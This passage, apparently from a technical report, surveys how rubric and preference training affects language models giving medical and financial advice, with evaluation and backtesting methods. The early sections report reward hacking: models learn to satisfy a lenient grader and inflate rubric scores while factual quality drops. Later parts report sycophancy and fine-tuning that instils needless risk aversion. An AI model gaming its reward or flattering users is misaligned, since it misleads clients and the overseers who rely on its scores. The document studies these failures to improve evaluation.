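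Supervised fine-tuning on example answers released with the same dataset did better than any of these rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as the best reward achieved, but lowered the model's score on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%. Even so, a developer should test whether training on good example answers is enough before building a reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines errors by the language model that grades answers during training. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With a weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were crediting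 a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or crediting a claim that the answer never stated.

Training with a stronger grader still made answers worse in some ways. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

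Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss in quality to rubrics that omit important faults, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The evidence against the weighted sum is more direct, because that study changed how the criteria were combined while keeping their wording. But regrouping the criteria recovered only a third of the loss, so faults that no criterion mentions could explain much of the rest. Both studies used language models as judges, and physicians might judge the loss to be larger or smaller. Until someone checks, a rise in a HealthBench score after rubric training, such as ClinAlign's, doesn't rule out a similar decline in other qualities.

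### Checks before and during training

A developer can find some of these problems before training by editing answers and seeing how the reward changes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of rewording an answer. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward. From these results, the developer could have anticipated what the model was likely to learn.

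The first checkpoints need to come early in training, because in a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The five checks below cover the faults described above.

The developer should plot the reward next to the model's accuracy on questions with known answers, with a separate line for each type of decision so that a collapse like the one in infertility diagnosis isn't lost in an average. Where there is no answer key, the answers should be judged by physicians or by a model from a different family than the training grader, since related models may share the grader's mistakes. With the weak grader that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, the training reward was still rising at the end of training, but the medical model's HealthBench score had peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

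They also propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop training. The developer collects the model's answers when it is shown the rubric, then compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' score peaked. Those judges also used the rubric, though, so this comparison can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

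To detect persuasive errors, physicians can review, under a realistic time limit, wrong answers the system gave before and after training. If they accept more of the wrong answers from after training, the system has become more dangerous even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

**Rare dangerous cases** need their own large test set. If a model makes a fatal error in 1% of such cases, a test of 20 cases has an 82% chance of finding no errors, while a test of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer should also count false alarms, because training may reduce missed emergencies by making the model too cautious. Less common treatments should be scored separately too. In the infertility study, GRPO improved the overall choice of treatment, but the F1 score for ICSI, in which a specialist injects a single sperm into an egg, fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

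A test of whether the model accepts false premises should challenge it after it has answered, sometimes in the name of a physician. Some of the challenges should be correct, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. The test should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases but a switch from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%.

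Ping and colleagues found that the tendency to give in varied more between questions than between models, so a handful of questions could give a misleading result. Evaluators should test each checkpoint on the same large set of questions. *MedPRESS* (2026) provides five-turn conversations that open with a medical question and in which a patient pressures the model, with and without an instruction to resist. Comparing the two versions shows whether a model's resistance depends on that instruction.

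**Calibration.** A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The developer can sort answers into bands by stated confidence and calculate

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, the error is zero. If it states 90% after training and is still right 60% of the time, the error is 30 percentage points. When confidence comes from the model's own probabilities, the developer can often correct this by dividing all the log-probability gaps by a constant, which lowers confidence without changing which answer comes first.

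Judges should compare old and new answers written to the same length limit, preferably one that suits a busy doctor. The developer can also check whether the essential warning appears in about the first hundred words. A shorter limit is useful for this test even though imposing one during training did little to improve the advice.

The developer should decide before training which declines in performance are unacceptable, for example that no checkpoint may miss more emergencies than the SFT model, whatever its reward. The highest-scoring checkpoint's score also tends to overstate its quality. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 2 points, the highest score will be nearly 4 points too high on average. Savage and colleagues avoided this by choosing their models on one set of cases and reporting results on another. The final comparison should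 also use separate cases, and it should include the SFT model because physicians preferred it in the infertility study.

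## Financial advice and lending: when the experts are advisers and loan officers

Financial outcomes seem easier to track than medical ones, because fund prices are published daily and banks know which borrowers stopped paying. But a single return is weak evidence of whether the advice was good, and the right advice can differ between two clients with identical accounts. The experts who label the training data may also earn a commission on one of the recommendations they are comparing.

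Take the client with $100,000 and the two funds whose fees differ by 0.8 percentage points a year. Suppose the funds hold different shares, so that the gap between their returns also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points a year. After $T$ years the average gap has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{T}$ points. The fee difference is twice as large as this error only when

$$T = \left(\frac{2\times 5}{0.8}\right)^2 \approx 156 \text{ years.}$$

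Adding clients doesn't test financial advice as well as adding patients tests medical advice, because ten thousand clients in the same fund share one outcome, while ten thousand patients with pneumonia provide roughly ten thousand separate ones. Fees are the exception, because funds publish them in advance and evaluators can check advice about them without waiting for results.

The client's tolerance for loss matters as much as the investment. Economists often describe the value of a portfolio to a client as

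$$U = \mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return and $\gamma$ is how strongly the client dislikes risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the example of a choice between portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. The table shows the risk-free return that two clients would find equally good.

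| Client | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates risk ($\gamma = 2$) | 4% | 8% |
| Dislikes risk ($\gamma = 8$) | 1% | −4% |

The wrong portfolio costs the first client the equivalent of 4 points a year and the second client 5. An adviser's label that B is better therefore can't be interpreted without a description of the client. If the training cases leave out risk tolerance and the clients are split evenly between the two kinds, the reward model learns that the portfolios are equally good, which is not true for either kind of client.

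### What advisers buy for themselves

Critics usually blame bad financial advice on commissions. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) tested that explanation by examining how advisers invested their own money. The study used trading records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering about 488,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. These advisers could recommend any mutual fund and had no legal duty to put clients' interests first.

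The advisers invested much as they told their clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, held too few different investments and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. The funds in their own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% in their clients' portfolios. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable passive investments. Over twenty years, for example, $100,000 grows to about $265,000 at 5% a year but to about $149,000 at 2%.

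The evidence suggests that advisers did not hold these funds only to persuade clients to buy them, since those who left the industry went on chasing returns and paying high fees. Advisers whose portfolios differed from their clients' favoured recent winners and high-fee funds even more than the clients did, and the average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients.

The clients also seem to have picked up their habits from the advisers. Linnainmaa and his co-authors followed clients whose adviser had died or retired, and found that the new adviser changed how they invested.

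This matters for preference training because the usual protections against bad labels depend on the expert knowing when a recommendation is poor. A developer might exclude advisers who earn commissions, hide which firm sells each fund, or ask "Which would you buy yourself?" instead of "Which would you recommend?" None of these steps would stop an adviser who sincerely believes in expensive funds from choosing one.

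Expertise doesn't always fail in this way. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research showing that pharmacists and chefs are less likely than other shoppers to pay extra for national brands when a cheaper equivalent is available. A pharmacist knows that both versions contain the same drug, but an adviser who picks a fund gets only noisy feedback and can easily mistake a good year for skill.

The study doesn't show that commissions are harmless. It notes that other advisers may respond to them, that other countries may differ, and that some firms may deliberately hire people who sincerely give expensive advice. The last explanation doesn't fit these two firms well, since their advisers were independent franchisees. Advisers may also help clients in ways that a comparison with passive funds misses. For example, a nervous client who would otherwise leave everything in cash could come out ahead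 even after high fees.

Choosing better advisers as labellers might help, but a developer shouldn't choose them by their returns. When the researchers ranked advisers by the pre-fee performance of their own portfolios, clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the top tenth. Part of that gap is probably luck, because advisers and clients often held the same funds and so had good or bad years together. It is safer to choose advisers by the fees and diversification of their own portfolios, which luck hardly affects.

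### What advisers say to clients

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different portfolios to financial advisers and recorded the advice. Some auditors said they wanted to chase past returns, a mistake that can earn an adviser money. Others held a lot of their employer's stock, which is also a mistake but doesn't earn the adviser anything, and still others already owned a well-diversified set of low-fee index funds, which track a market.

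Advisers failed to correct the auditors' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for advisers. They pushed funds with higher fees even when clients already had a low-fee, diversified portfolio. Schoar (2015), in a statement to a congressional forum (*Middle Class Economics Forum*), reported that the auditors made more than 250 visits in the Boston area. Advisers strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50% of sessions and encouraged index funds in 7.5%. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

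If advisers split in the same proportion when comparing answers, the amplification of habits described earlier would produce a system that almost never recommends an index fund. Transcripts of such meetings would also be poor examples for SFT, because a model could learn from them to agree with clients' errors whenever they favour an expensive product.

Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers. This suggests that obligations and pay do matter, though people who choose the stricter role may have differed from brokers to begin with. A developer has to guard against both causes of bad labels, one by removing the commission and the other by using evidence from outside the profession, such as the long-run effect of fees.

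### Loan officers' discretion

Nobody can test loan officers as Linnainmaa and his co-authors tested advisers, because loan officers don't lend their own money. Their decisions are also hard to interpret. Suppose an officer approves a loan after meeting an applicant whose file is borderline. The officer may have learned that the applicant is about to sign a large contract, or may simply trust people from a similar background. The recorded approval is the same in both cases, and a reward model would learn from both.

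Repayment data can help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 10% of loans with a certain score usually default. If only 6% of the loans that officers approve as exceptions at that score default, the officers probably know something that isn't in the file. If the exceptions favour one group and 14% of them default, favouritism is a better explanation.

Loan officers' pay can distort the labels too. A bonus for each new loan gives them a reason to approve doubtful ones, while a penalty for each default gives them a reason to refuse people who would probably have repaid.

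The lender's outcome also differs from the borrower's. A loan can be profitable because the borrower pays late fees for years, and when a bank refuses a creditworthy applicant, it loses a little interest but the applicant may lose a business. A system trained on loan officers' preferences, or to minimise defaults, could benefit the bank while raising $H$, the expected harm to clients.

### Fin-Ally: polite answers against rude ones

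None of the three training studies below used loan officers' judgements, and none followed clients over time. Das, Mathur and colleagues (2025) come closest to using expert preferences in *Fin-Ally*. They built 1,417 conversations from questions on public finance forums, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on them, and then trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, generated the answers for the preference pairs, and two financial experts validated them. The preferred answers were polite and took account of the context, while the rejected ones contained sarcasm, stereotypes or misleading claims. If the preferred answers in the training pairs are both more polite and more accurate, a model can satisfy the training objective by learning only to be polite.

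The tests can't rule this out. With the same added context, the model's politeness score rose from 38.2 before DPO to 52.0 after it, and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, rose from 26.1 to 36.8. Expert annotators also rated 140 samples for fluency, adequacy, consistency, financial vocabulary and readability. None of these tests measured whether a client would pay less, take a suitable risk or avoid a loss.

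In one of the paper's examples, a different model gave a polite but wrong answer after DPO. Its answer described a stock that trades on two exchanges as having one exchange that acts as a backup for the other, when in fact investors can buy the stock on either.

A more useful set of pairs would keep the tone constant. For example, the developer could show the expert two equally courteous answers that recommend the same kind of fund, one with five times the fee of the other.

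### Hindsight Preference Optimization: a judge that knows what happened

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory*, replaced the expert with a language-model judge that was given the outcome. Their system takes a chart of twenty days of share prices and writes advice for the next five days, with a forecast, possible scenarios, reasons and an estimate of risk. The judge is given the same chart extended by those five days and ranks several candidate answers. The best and worst answers become a training pair for DPO.

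The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,395 examples from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on 365 from 2017, all from five large technology companies. They scored the forecast direction on the 235 test examples in which the price moved by at least 1%.

| Forecaster | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| The small model before training | 50.7% |
| After SFT on the best-ranked answers | 53.3% |
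| After hindsight DPO | 57.9% |
| The 235-billion-parameter model that wrote the SFT examples | 51.9% |
| Always answering "up" | 68.1% |

The last row follows from the makeup of the test set, in which 160 of the 235 price moves were rises. The paper's detailed results are worse for the DPO model than the overall comparison. The model correctly identified 72.0% of the rises but only 27.7% of the falls. It therefore predicted a rise before 72.3% of the falls, almost the same rate as before rises, so its forecasts were practically unrelated to what happened next.

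DPO raised the score mainly by making the model predict "up" more often, in about 72% of cases compared with 65% after SFT. This helped because most of the prices rose. Cui and his co-authors say that the market mostly rose during the years they used, so the judge would often have had reason to rank optimistic advice first. In a falling market, the same training could have made the model's forecasts worse.

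A second language model, which also saw the outcomes, preferred the DPO model's advice to the large model's 56.8% of the time. Cui and colleagues argue that hindsight lets a judge tell sound analysis from a lucky guess. But when the judge sees only one outcome per chart, hindsight can make the two harder to tell apart, just as physicians rated the same reasoning lower when the patient was harmed. The study measured forecasts and writing quality, not anyone's gains, losses or exposure to risk.

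Hindsight may still be useful when the outcome reveals a foreseeable mistake. For example, a judge could check whether the advice included a warning about a loan repayment that everyone knew was due.

### GRPO for business advice: a rubric and a separate audit

In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) at Intuit, an accounting-software company, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to advise small businesses on raising gross profit. They used GRPO with twelve candidate answers per business, and Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer on a rubric. No human expert labelled or reviewed the advice.

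The rubric has ten quality criteria, such as quoting a real figure from the accounts, naming a specific supplier or product and stating the main risk. An eleventh criterion reduces the quality score to zero if the judge decides that the advice would seriously harm the business. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, this prevents high marks on other criteria from offsetting the harm, but only when the judge notices the danger.

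The researchers worried that the model would learn to please the judge, so they also estimated what the advice would do to profit. Another language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 standard business actions. For every past business $i$ in the records, they then calculated

$$\phi_i = \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0 + \frac{A_i}{\hat e}\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_1) - \frac{1-A_i}{1-\hat e}\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_0).$$

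Here $Y_i$ is the growth in gross profit over a year, $A_i$ is 1 if the business took the action and 0 if it took another, and $\hat e$ is the predicted probability of taking it. $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted growth with and without the action. Suppose the models predict growth of 6% with the action and 4% without it, and a 25% chance that the business takes it. If the business takes the action and grows by 8%, then $\phi_i = 2 + 4\times 2 = 10$ percentage points. Individual values vary widely, so the researchers average them over similar businesses. The average is unbiased if either the growth predictions or the probabilities are right, provided the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the profit.

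| Model | Rubric score out of 10 | Estimated gain in profit growth (points) | Advice with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 8.46 | 1.70 | 19.4% |
| After GRPO | 9.51 | 2.28 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 1.04 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.82 | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the judge) | 8.98 | −0.25 | 36.2% |

Training improved both the rubric score and the estimated gain, which is better evidence than a higher rubric score alone. The judge's own advice had the worst estimated effect in the study, yet training on its scores improved another model's advice. This fits the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one. The rubric is still a poor guide to profit, since the untrained model ranked last of the six models on the rubric but second on the estimated gain.

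The profit figures are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. Ben Shoham and colleagues calculated the intervals from repeated runs of each model while holding the estimated effect of every action fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty in those effects. If thriving businesses are more likely to raise prices, for reasons the accounts don't show, the audit overrates every model that recommends raising prices. It also leaves out advice that matched none of the 60 actions.

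No business in the study received the advice and acted on it, so the gain is only a prediction about clients. Higher gross profit also isn't always what an owner needs. For example, an owner who is about to run out of cash may need to delay a profitable expansion.

### How training changes appetite for risk

Training can change how much risk a model recommends even when none of the examples mention investing. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb, and held back a quarter of them for validation. Most of the original model's answers described it as risk-neutral. After training on all three kinds of example, 98% described it as risk-averse.

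The training changed the model's choices as well as how it described itself. The trained model put less money into a risky bet and shifted from a fund of American shares towards government bonds, and instructing it to prefer risk didn't fully undo this. When it used companies' earnings calls to predict their future investment, its average score fell from 0.124 to 0.001, which made the forecasts almost useless.

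This experiment shows that training a model on examples of caution in one field can make it more cautious in another. It used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a very small dataset with an old model, so it doesn't show what RLHF does to current systems. Needless caution also harms a client saving over thirty years, though the harm is less visible than losses in a crash.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to set a model's risk tolerance. They took formulas describing different attitudes to risk, used each formula to pick one lottery from each of thousands of pairs, and trained six small models to make the same choices. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't work. After SFT the models matched the formula on 58–97% of new choices, and after DPO on 85–98%. DPO did better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and formula.

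The labels came from a formula that applies one rule consistently. Advisers disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier judgments, so real preference data would probably give a weaker result. The method is still promising because it lets a developer choose a tolerance for risk and check whether training has produced it.

The model that Wang and colleagues trained to seek risk also rated risky activities as less risky on a standard questionnaire. This side effect is worrying because a financial system needs to separate how much risk it recommends from how large it judges the risk to be. It can recommend shares to one client and bonds to another, but it should give both the same estimate of how much the shares could fall.

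Current models differ in how much risk they choose when nobody specifies a level. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to choose between assets with stated returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, but the degree varied by company, so the same client could receive different portfolios from different companies' models. The models ranked assets consistently and avoided options that were plainly worse. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third option that nobody should choose, altered how strongly they preferred one asset to another, which matters most when the options are close.

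The study required single-token answers, so a model that reasons at length first might do better. It also doesn't compare models before and after RLHF, so it can't show where their caution came from. Buchanan and Foster did find that fine-tuning could precisely set a chosen level of risk aversion. A system with many clients should take that level as an input for each client, because any single setting will be wrong for most of them.

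### Whether clients can recognise good advice

Financial systems often advise clients directly, whereas medical systems usually reach patients through a doctor. Clients may be unable to tell whether the financial advice they get is any good.

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested a language model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) as a financial adviser with 64 people, 60 of whom provided usable data. Each participant read a short description of an investor and played that person in a conversation with the model. The model first asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four stocks one at a time. The participant ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared the ranking with a financial expert's scores of how well each stock suited the investor.

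They measured the match with Spearman's correlation. For four stocks without ties this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a stock's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and swapping two neighbouring stocks gives 0.8.

| Version of the adviser | Average match with the expert |
|---|---|
| Not told the client's preferences | 0.11 |
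| Told the preferences it had gathered | 0.31 |
| The same, when it had understood the client | 0.48 |
| The same, when it had misunderstood the client | −0.23 |

When the model got the client's preferences wrong, participants' rankings contradicted the expert's. This happened mostly with the investor looking for risky, undervalued companies. A human expert correctly identified 89% of that investor's preferences, while the model identified about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some participants had confused technical terms, and the model sometimes invented preferences when the answers were vague or contradictory.

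Participants didn't notice the difference in quality. They rated the personalised adviser and the uninformed one about the same for trust, usefulness and understanding of their needs. The only clear difference in ratings was that the personalised adviser scored higher for providing the necessary knowledge.

A second group compared two adviser personalities, which the researchers created through the model's instructions. The extroverted adviser led to worse rankings than the conscientious one (0.12 compared with 0.26), but participants were more willing to use it again (5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9). The extroverted adviser used more positive words and tended to skip serious drawbacks. With about thirty people in the comparison, the difference in rankings could be due to chance, though the difference in willingness to use the adviser again probably isn't.

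These participants were playing a role with no money at stake, the model was small, and one expert set the standard for suitability. Even so, Takayanagi and colleagues give a good reason not to train a financial system on clients' ratings, because training would reward the extroverted version more whether or not its advice was worse.

### Backtests without future information

A backtest runs a system on past data as if each decision were new. It costs little to run, but its results are useless if information from the future leaks in. As a basic precaution, the hindsight study trained on earlier years and tested on a later one. It also left names and dates off the charts, though some information may still have leaked.

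One problem is the choice of companies. The test used Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, but an investor listing the five largest American companies at the start of 2013 would have named a different five. Choosing companies that later grew makes optimistic advice look wise. In a fair backtest, companies are chosen by a rule that someone could have followed at the time, and those that later collapsed are kept in.

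The model's memory is another problem. If a model was trained in 2025, its training data may include a good deal about share prices in 2017. Hiding the company's name helps, but some of the answers that Cui and his co-authors print quote a price range of $157 to $176, so the charts seem to have shown prices. It is safer to test the model on events after its training data ends, even if that leaves only a few months to test.

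The developer should also leave a gap between the training and test periods. The outcome of a training example from the last day of 2016 falls in the first week of 2017, so it could overlap with the first test case. Firms also revise their accounts later, so the system should be given only the figures that were public on the date of each example.

Finally, an evaluation should compare the system with a simple baseline and include realistic trading costs. In the hindsight study, a baseline that always predicted "up" was enough to expose the problem. For investment advice, a cheap index fund with the same level of risk is a better comparison. If a system has its client sell one share and buy another each week, at 0.1% per trade, the client pays about 10% a year in trading costs.

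### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

We can't observe the outcome of business advice that nobody followed or a loan that nobody made. Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those borrowers (5%) default. A new system would also approve 600, including 500 whom the officers approved and 100 whom they refused. Of the 500, 20 (4%) defaulted, but we don't know how many of the other 100 would have, because the officers refused them loans.

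A developer who tests the system on existing loans and sees a default rate of 4% can't conclude that it beats the officers, because that depends on the other 100 people, whom the test leaves out.

| Default rate among the 100 whom officers refused | Defaults among all 600 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 30 | 5.0% |
| 25% | 45 | 7.5% |

If officers had good reasons for refusing these people, the last row may be closest to the truth, and the new system would cause 50% more defaults than the officers did. Some lenders estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with similar files. This assumes that the officers' extra knowledge was worthless, but the test is partly meant to find out whether it was.

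A lender can get real evidence by approving a random sample of applicants whom the system would accept and the officers would refuse. The sample has to be fairly large. If 10 of 100 such borrowers default, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%, and it takes about 1,000 loans to narrow this to 8–12%. Default harms borrowers as well as the bank, so the loans should be small, and the lender should exclude anyone who clearly can't afford the payments.

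Comparing strict and lenient loan officers can estimate the risk of borderline applicants without the cost of new lending. Suppose applicants reach officers more or less at random. For every 100 applicants, a strict officer makes 55 loans with 2 defaults, and a lenient one makes 65 loans with 3.5 defaults on average. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have, the 10 extra loans account for 1.5 defaults, a rate of 15%. This comparison can't estimate the risk of applicants whom even the lenient officer refuses.

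### Fair-lending comparisons

A first check is to compare approval rates between groups. If a system approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio is 0.75. Analysts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, a rule of thumb that comes from American employment law. The groups may differ in income or debt, so the next step is to compare applicants with similar finances.

That comparison can hide discrimination as well as reveal it. If officers have long refused loans to people from one district, a system trained on their decisions may give applicants from that district lower scores. Comparing only applicants from the same district would then make their treatment look equal. The developer should check whether each factor predicts repayment or only predicts officers' past decisions.

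Average default rates can mislead as a test of whether a lender demands more from one group. Borrowers held to a stricter standard should default less, but a group's average also depends on how risk is spread among its borrowers. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. In one group, half of the borrowers have a risk of 1% and half have a risk of 9%, for an average of 5%. In the other group, everyone has a risk of 8%. Someone looking at the averages would conclude that the bank was stricter with the first group, even though it applied the same rule to both.

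The developer should therefore compare borderline borrowers, by repeating the calculation with strict and lenient officers for each group. If the extra loans made by lenient officers default 15% of the time in one group and 5% in the other, officers have been holding the second group to a higher standard. A system trained on their preferences would learn to do the same.

After training, the developer can test the system by swapping names and other signs of group membership in otherwise identical files, as in the medical audits. Training several versions with different inputs is also worthwhile. If one predicts repayment as well as the others and refuses fewer creditworthy applicants from the disadvantaged group, there is little reason to use another.

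### Suitability checks

A suitability check assesses whether a recommendation fits a particular client. A program can do parts of this without an expert. It can check whether the client will need the money before the investment matures, whether a plausible loss would leave them unable to pay the rent, and whether they have too much invested in one company. It can also search for a cheaper fund with the same holdings. This search is useful for every client, because risk tolerance is no reason to pay more for the same investment.

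The developer can also test the system by changing one detail of a case at a time. Shortening the time until retirement from thirty years to two should normally lead to a more cautious recommendation. Changing the order of the funds, or adding an obviously worse one, should make no difference. The estimated chance of a large loss should stay the same when only the client's attitude to risk changes.

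The system's understanding of the client should be scored separately, because Takayanagi and his co-authors found that a misunderstanding could make useful advice harmful. One simple safeguard is to have the system restate its understanding in dollars, so that a client who doesn't know what volatility means can still correct it. For example, it could say, "You could accept seeing $100,000 fall to $70,000 in a bad year."

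Experts remain useful for questions that rules don't settle, such as whether a client should pay off a mortgage or save for a child's education. The experts who judge these cases should see the full costs of each option, and they should include people who don't sell investments, such as debt counsellors.

### Trials that measure costs, risk and losses

A trial could randomly assign clients to the system before preference training, the system after it, or the usual advice. If human advisers pass on the recommendations, randomising advisers is better than randomising clients, because an adviser who learns something from one version may use it with all their clients.

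Fees should be one of the main results. Suppose the fees that clients pay vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{2\times(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.8^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}000 \text{ clients.}$$

If the developer measured returns instead, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same calculation gives about 157,000 clients per group. Even that is too optimistic, because clients hold many of the same investments and don't provide independent results. (A trial that randomises advisers needs more clients than the formula suggests, for a similar reason.)

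The trial should also record how often clients trade, how well they diversify, and whether their investments could lose more than the clients said they could bear. A low-fee portfolio isn't safe if it holds only one company's shares. For loans, the results should include missed payments, total interest and fees, and what happened to applicants the system refused.

Some harms appear only in a bad market. A client may accept a risky portfolio for years, then sell everything after a 30% fall. If possible, the trial should run long enough to include a large fall, and it should record who sold and how much they lost. It should report the worst-affected clients separately, because a small average saving in fees wouldn't make up for a few people losing the money they needed to live on.

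## Testing whether clinical recommendations are safer in use

Serious harm from medical advice is rare, so a trial needs many patients to measure it, and a bad system could injure some of them. Developers should therefore start with safer tests. They can run the system on past cases, look closely at the patients a mistake would harm most, and then run it on current patients without showing anyone the advice. A randomised trial comes last and is the only one of these tests that can show whether patients do better.

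### Past cases with an independent answer

The system should be tested on cases it wasn't trained on, preferably from another hospital or a later year. The right answers shouldn't come from the kind of expert whose judgements trained it. For the woman with pneumonia, the laboratory may eventually identify the bacterium and the drugs that kill it. Evaluators can then limit the system to what her doctor knew on the first evening and check whether the antibiotic it recommends would have killed the bacterium. This check isn't possible when the laboratory finds no bacterium. A drug that kills the bacterium can still damage her kidneys, so evaluators also need to check the dose and side effects.

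Published teaching cases are convenient but make weaker tests, because the model may have read the cases and their answers during training. The result also depends on which parts of the work are scored. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes a test of 21 models on 29 published cases. Its score covers possible diagnoses, choice of tests, final diagnosis and treatment, and reflects uneven performance across these stages, which a plain average can hide.

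Good results on records are a reason to run a trial, but they don't show what happens when a person has to use the system. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that a model outperformed physicians on published cases and emergency-room data, and it treats this result as a reason for a trial. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that models with good benchmark results did much worse when members of the public typed the questions. People often didn't know what to tell the model, and they struggled to separate its good information from its bad. Doctors would presumably do better at both, but a test on tidy records can't show how much better.

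### Rare emergencies and small groups of patients

An average can improve while a small group of patients becomes less safe, as happened with the simulated emergencies.

Evaluators can find such a group more easily if they give the old and new versions the same cases. For example, the old version might miss 20 of 1,000 emergencies and the new one 40. The emergencies that both caught or both missed don't help show which version is safer. If the new version alone missed 30 and the old version alone missed 10, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about twice in 1,000 tests.

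Emergencies are hard to collect for testing because hospital records label only the ones that somebody recognised. A system that learned from the same doctors will tend to recognise those too, so evaluators should also look for missed emergencies among patients who went home and came back much sicker.

Evaluators should choose which groups to examine before they see any results. If no group truly differs, twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level still have a 64% chance of showing at least one significant difference.

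### HealthBench Professional and circular testing

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests chatbots on the tasks clinicians use them for. Physicians wrote the conversations and the scoring criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*, physicians working in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access, wrote answers to serve as a human baseline.

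OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0 and the physicians scored 43.7, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports. (Another company's model has since done better. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 66.0.)

The system may have scored higher than physicians partly because a physician answering a colleague may leave out what any colleague knows. It may also have mentioned a drug interaction that the physician forgot. Both raise the system's relative score, but only mentioning the interaction could prevent harm, so the score difference alone is not a good reason to conclude that physicians give more dangerous advice.

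The problem gets worse if physicians' approval also shaped the system. As described earlier, training can raise the judge's error along with the answer's true quality $q$. That error has one part, $s$, that most of the profession shares and another, $u$, that is peculiar to each physician. If new physicians then do the testing, the improvement they see is roughly

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Delta q + \Delta s.$$

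Using new physicians usefully removes $u$ but not $s$. If most physicians overrate long lists of tests, the new panel will also favour a model that learned to write them. OpenAI turns physicians' reviews into the criteria its researchers use to measure progress, so the researchers may be relying on similar judgements both to guide improvements and to evaluate them.

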